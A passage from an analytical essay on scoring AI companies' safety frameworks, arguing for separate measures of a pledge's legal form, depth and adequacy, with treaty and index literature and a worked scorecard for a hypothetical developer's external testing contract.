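Multiplying scores can create unintended trade-offs. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy. In 2010 it switched from an average of the three to a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that under the new index an extra year of life expectancy added as much to a country's score as 51 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised annual income by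 52 cents a person would have increased the country's score.

This happens because raising one factor adds more to the product when the others are high, which may be what the scorer wants for pledges. Raising the form score by 0.1 adds 0.08 to B's product but only 0.01 to A's. This makes sense because a better guarantee adds little to a promise that requires little. The product also gives the company behind A a reason to deepen its pledge, since raising its depth score by 0.1 would double its overall score.

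### Reporting two numbers and no total

Scorers can avoid the problem by publishing form and depth separately. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012), Ravallion doubts that composite indices whose components and weights are chosen with little guidance from theory add much to a "dashboard" that shows each component by itself. An index combining form and depth would have the same weakness, because no theory establishes how many points of legal form are worth a point of depth.

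Separate numbers also let researchers study how form and depth are related. Experts in the climate survey rated the ambition and credibility of pledges separately, and they rated the most ambitious pledges as the most credible, even though many people had feared that governments would make bold promises they did not intend to keep. Researchers could not have found this with a single combined rating. They will also need separate numbers to learn whether AI companies promise less once a law binds them.

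One argument for combining the two scores into a total is that a single figure shows more simply whether things have improved. Heys, in *Composite indices*, describes an "age-old debate" among statisticians over whether to publish one figure or many. Another argument is that a company with two scores can advertise the better one, so Rowan would put its 0.9 for form in a press release. According to the OECD handbook, a composite can be valid without objectively correct weights if its makers are open about how they built it.

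For AI frameworks, separate scores for depth and form seem better than a single total. Only about a dozen companies have published a framework, so all the scores would fit in a short table. Scorers could still combine dozens of detailed criteria into the form score, as long as they kept depth out of it. If they do publish a total, they should print both scores beside it and say which weights would change the ranking.

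Depth may need more than one score. Bernauer et al. argue that researchers should treat the depth of international agreements as having several dimensions. For example, an AI company's framework might require it to publish much more than before without requiring any new safeguards. Averaging the two would understate the change in publication and overstate the change in safeguards.

### Whether scorers would only be guessing

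Any score for depth is a guess, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without its pledge. But people who read a ranking by form alone as a ranking of strength are also guessing, because they are assuming that all the pledges are equally deep, which is probably wrong.

The climate survey suggests that scorers could do better by consulting experts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Kassel asked senior officials and scientists how ambitious their own and other countries' pledges were, given each country's economic strength. Ambition in this sense is close to depth but not the same. The researchers acknowledge that such experts are often overconfident and may want to flatter their own governments, so they promised anonymity to reduce the problem.

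For AI, scorers could survey former employees, outside testers and safety researchers at rival companies. Suppose a company promises 20 days of testing, and five people estimate that it would otherwise do 5, 8, 10, 12 and 20 days. The middle estimate is 10 days, so the promise has a depth of 10 days, with a range from 0 to 15. Scorers should publish the range too, since one of the five thinks the promise adds nothing. This survey would probably be less reliable than the climate one, because fewer people know what happens inside an AI company, and many of them have a financial interest in that company or a competitor.

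### Developers that already act well

A careful developer may score low on depth because it has little left to change. It could also score low on form. Stelling and colleagues say that their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents. Such a company, if it promises only what it already does in two vague pages, could come last on both measures even if its laboratory is the safest in the industry.

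That would be a fair rating of the pledge but not of the company. A scorecard should therefore be labeled as a rating of promises and show each company's current conduct next to them. It can also measure depth from more than one baseline, since a promise that adds nothing to a company's own practice may still go well beyond the practice of its peers.

Using the peers' practice also reduces the incentive to delay a new safeguard until after promising it, because a company has much less influence over what its peers do.

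### Firm promises that may grow deeper

Another argument for giving Rowan a high score is that a firm, shallow promise can stop a company from weakening its safeguards. This is a good reason not to score such promises as zero automatically. But if the scorer estimates how likely the safeguards were to weaken without the pledge, this benefit is already included in expected depth, and adding points for firmness on the same grounds would count it twice.

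A shallow promise can also be a first step. Governments followed a vague ozone convention with deep cuts, and Abbott and colleagues describe how the human rights regime began with an explicitly aspirational declaration and later gained a binding covenant. The whaling regime is closer to Rowan's case because its legal form stayed much the same while its content changed. Its members eventually suspended all commercial whaling under the same convention that had once allowed excessive quotas.

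Downs and colleagues agree that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they doubt that it can go much further without more enforcement. In one of their examples, a plan to protect the Mediterranean, governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution then increased. But the plan was loose as well as shallow, so it does not show what would have happened with a firmer one.

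Scorers can credit a deeper commitment when it is made, or earlier if the current text already requires it. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, governments are supposed to submit stronger pledges every five years. A company could similarly promise 10 days of testing this year, 15 next year and 20 the year after. Without such a schedule, scorers have no good reason to assume that a framework will become deeper, because the company could just as easily weaken it.

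### Vague promises to do a lot

A scorer who cares about depth might be too generous to vague promises. Pledge B's depth of 0.8 may hold only on its most demanding reading. If B says that the company will "greatly expand" its testing, a more modest reading might give a depth of 0.2. The product of form and depth would then be 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, below A's 0.09.

A scorer could sensibly use the least demanding reading that a reasonable person could defend, and publish the most demanding one beside it. Companies would then get full credit for a deep promise only if they wrote it clearly. But B's vagueness has also lowered its score for form, so multiplying the two scores would penalize B twice. The OECD handbook warns against such double counting. A scorer who wants to multiply the scores should leave precision out of the score for form, or replace that score with a direct estimate of the chance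 that the company keeps the promise.

### States and companies

Most of the theory behind depth comes from the study of treaties, which are very different from a framework that one company can rewrite. The definition of depth still applies, since it requires only a party, a promise and an estimate of what the party would otherwise have done. The selection argument also applies, perhaps more strongly, because a company can choose exactly the promises it expects to keep, while a government has to negotiate its promises with others.

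The theory of enforcement is harder to apply to companies. If one country breaks a tariff agreement, the other can raise its own tariffs, but nobody can retaliate in the same way against a company that skips a test. The company's reputation might suffer instead.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that breaking a promise damages a state's reputation less than many scholars assume. It gives other states reason to distrust only those of the offender's agreements that face similar pressures and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. By the same reasoning, a company that cuts its testing to beat a rival gives people reason to doubt its promise to delay dangerous models, but little reason to doubt that it will pay its suppliers. They make an exception for new states, whose partners have few other dealings to judge them by. Young AI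 companies may be similar, so a single breach could affect their reputations more widely.

The ability to revise a promise matters most for scoring. A company that deletes a promise the week before it would have to act on it has not broken its framework. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a promise will still be in the text when it matters, and a 90 percent chance that the company will keep it if it is. The chance that the promise will both remain and be kept is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. A scorer who looked only at the company's compliance record would use 90 percent and expect the promise to change the company's conduct twice as much.

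### Adequacy as a third question

Even a pledge that is both firm and deep may not be enough, so adequacy needs its own entry on the scorecard.

Multiplying adequacy by depth would produce odd results. A company that had always tested thoroughly and promised to continue might score zero, because its promise, though adequate, had no depth.

A pledge can also be inadequate even if it is the most a party can manage. For example, a small AI company might promise all the testing it can afford, but that could still be less than its model needs.

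Climate analysts have an agreed temperature goal, but AI companies have rarely said how much risk they would accept. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 percent on defining this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Scorers who want to judge adequacy therefore have to choose their own standard, and they should publish it so that readers who would accept more or less risk can judge for themselves.

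### A scorecard for one pledge

Suppose a developer called Juniper signs a two-year contract with an independent testing firm. Before each release, four of the firm's experts will have 12 working days to try to get past the model's safeguards. The firm will state publicly whether it got the full 12 days. If it did not, an arbitrator can order Juniper to pay $5 million.

Juniper currently gives outside testers 10 days. The scorers ask several former employees and industry experts how many days Juniper would allow under competitive pressure by the second year if it had no contract. Their middle estimate is 4 days, with a range of 2 to 9. A separate panel of testers thinks it would take 25 to 40 days to find most of the serious weaknesses in a model like Juniper's.

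| Question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Form: obligation | High | Juniper cannot change the contract alone |
| Form: precision | High | The contract states the number of experts and days |
| Form: delegation | High | An outside arbitrator settles disputes |
| Depth compared with current practice | 2 days per model | 12 − 10 |
| Depth compared with what competition would lead to | 8 days per model, with a range from 3 to 10 | 12 − 4 |
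| Adequacy | Inadequate | 13 to 28 days short of the panel's estimate |

If Juniper has a 90 percent chance of keeping the promise, and a broken promise adds nothing, the expected change is 1.8 days per model from the first baseline and 7.2 from the second. The lower figure suits a reader who thinks Juniper would have resisted pressure from its competitors, and the higher one suits a reader who expects a fierce race.

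If Juniper changed the 12 days of testing to 30 and left the rest of the contract alone, the contract's marks for form would stay the same. Its depth would rise to 20 or 26 days, and 30 days might be enough.
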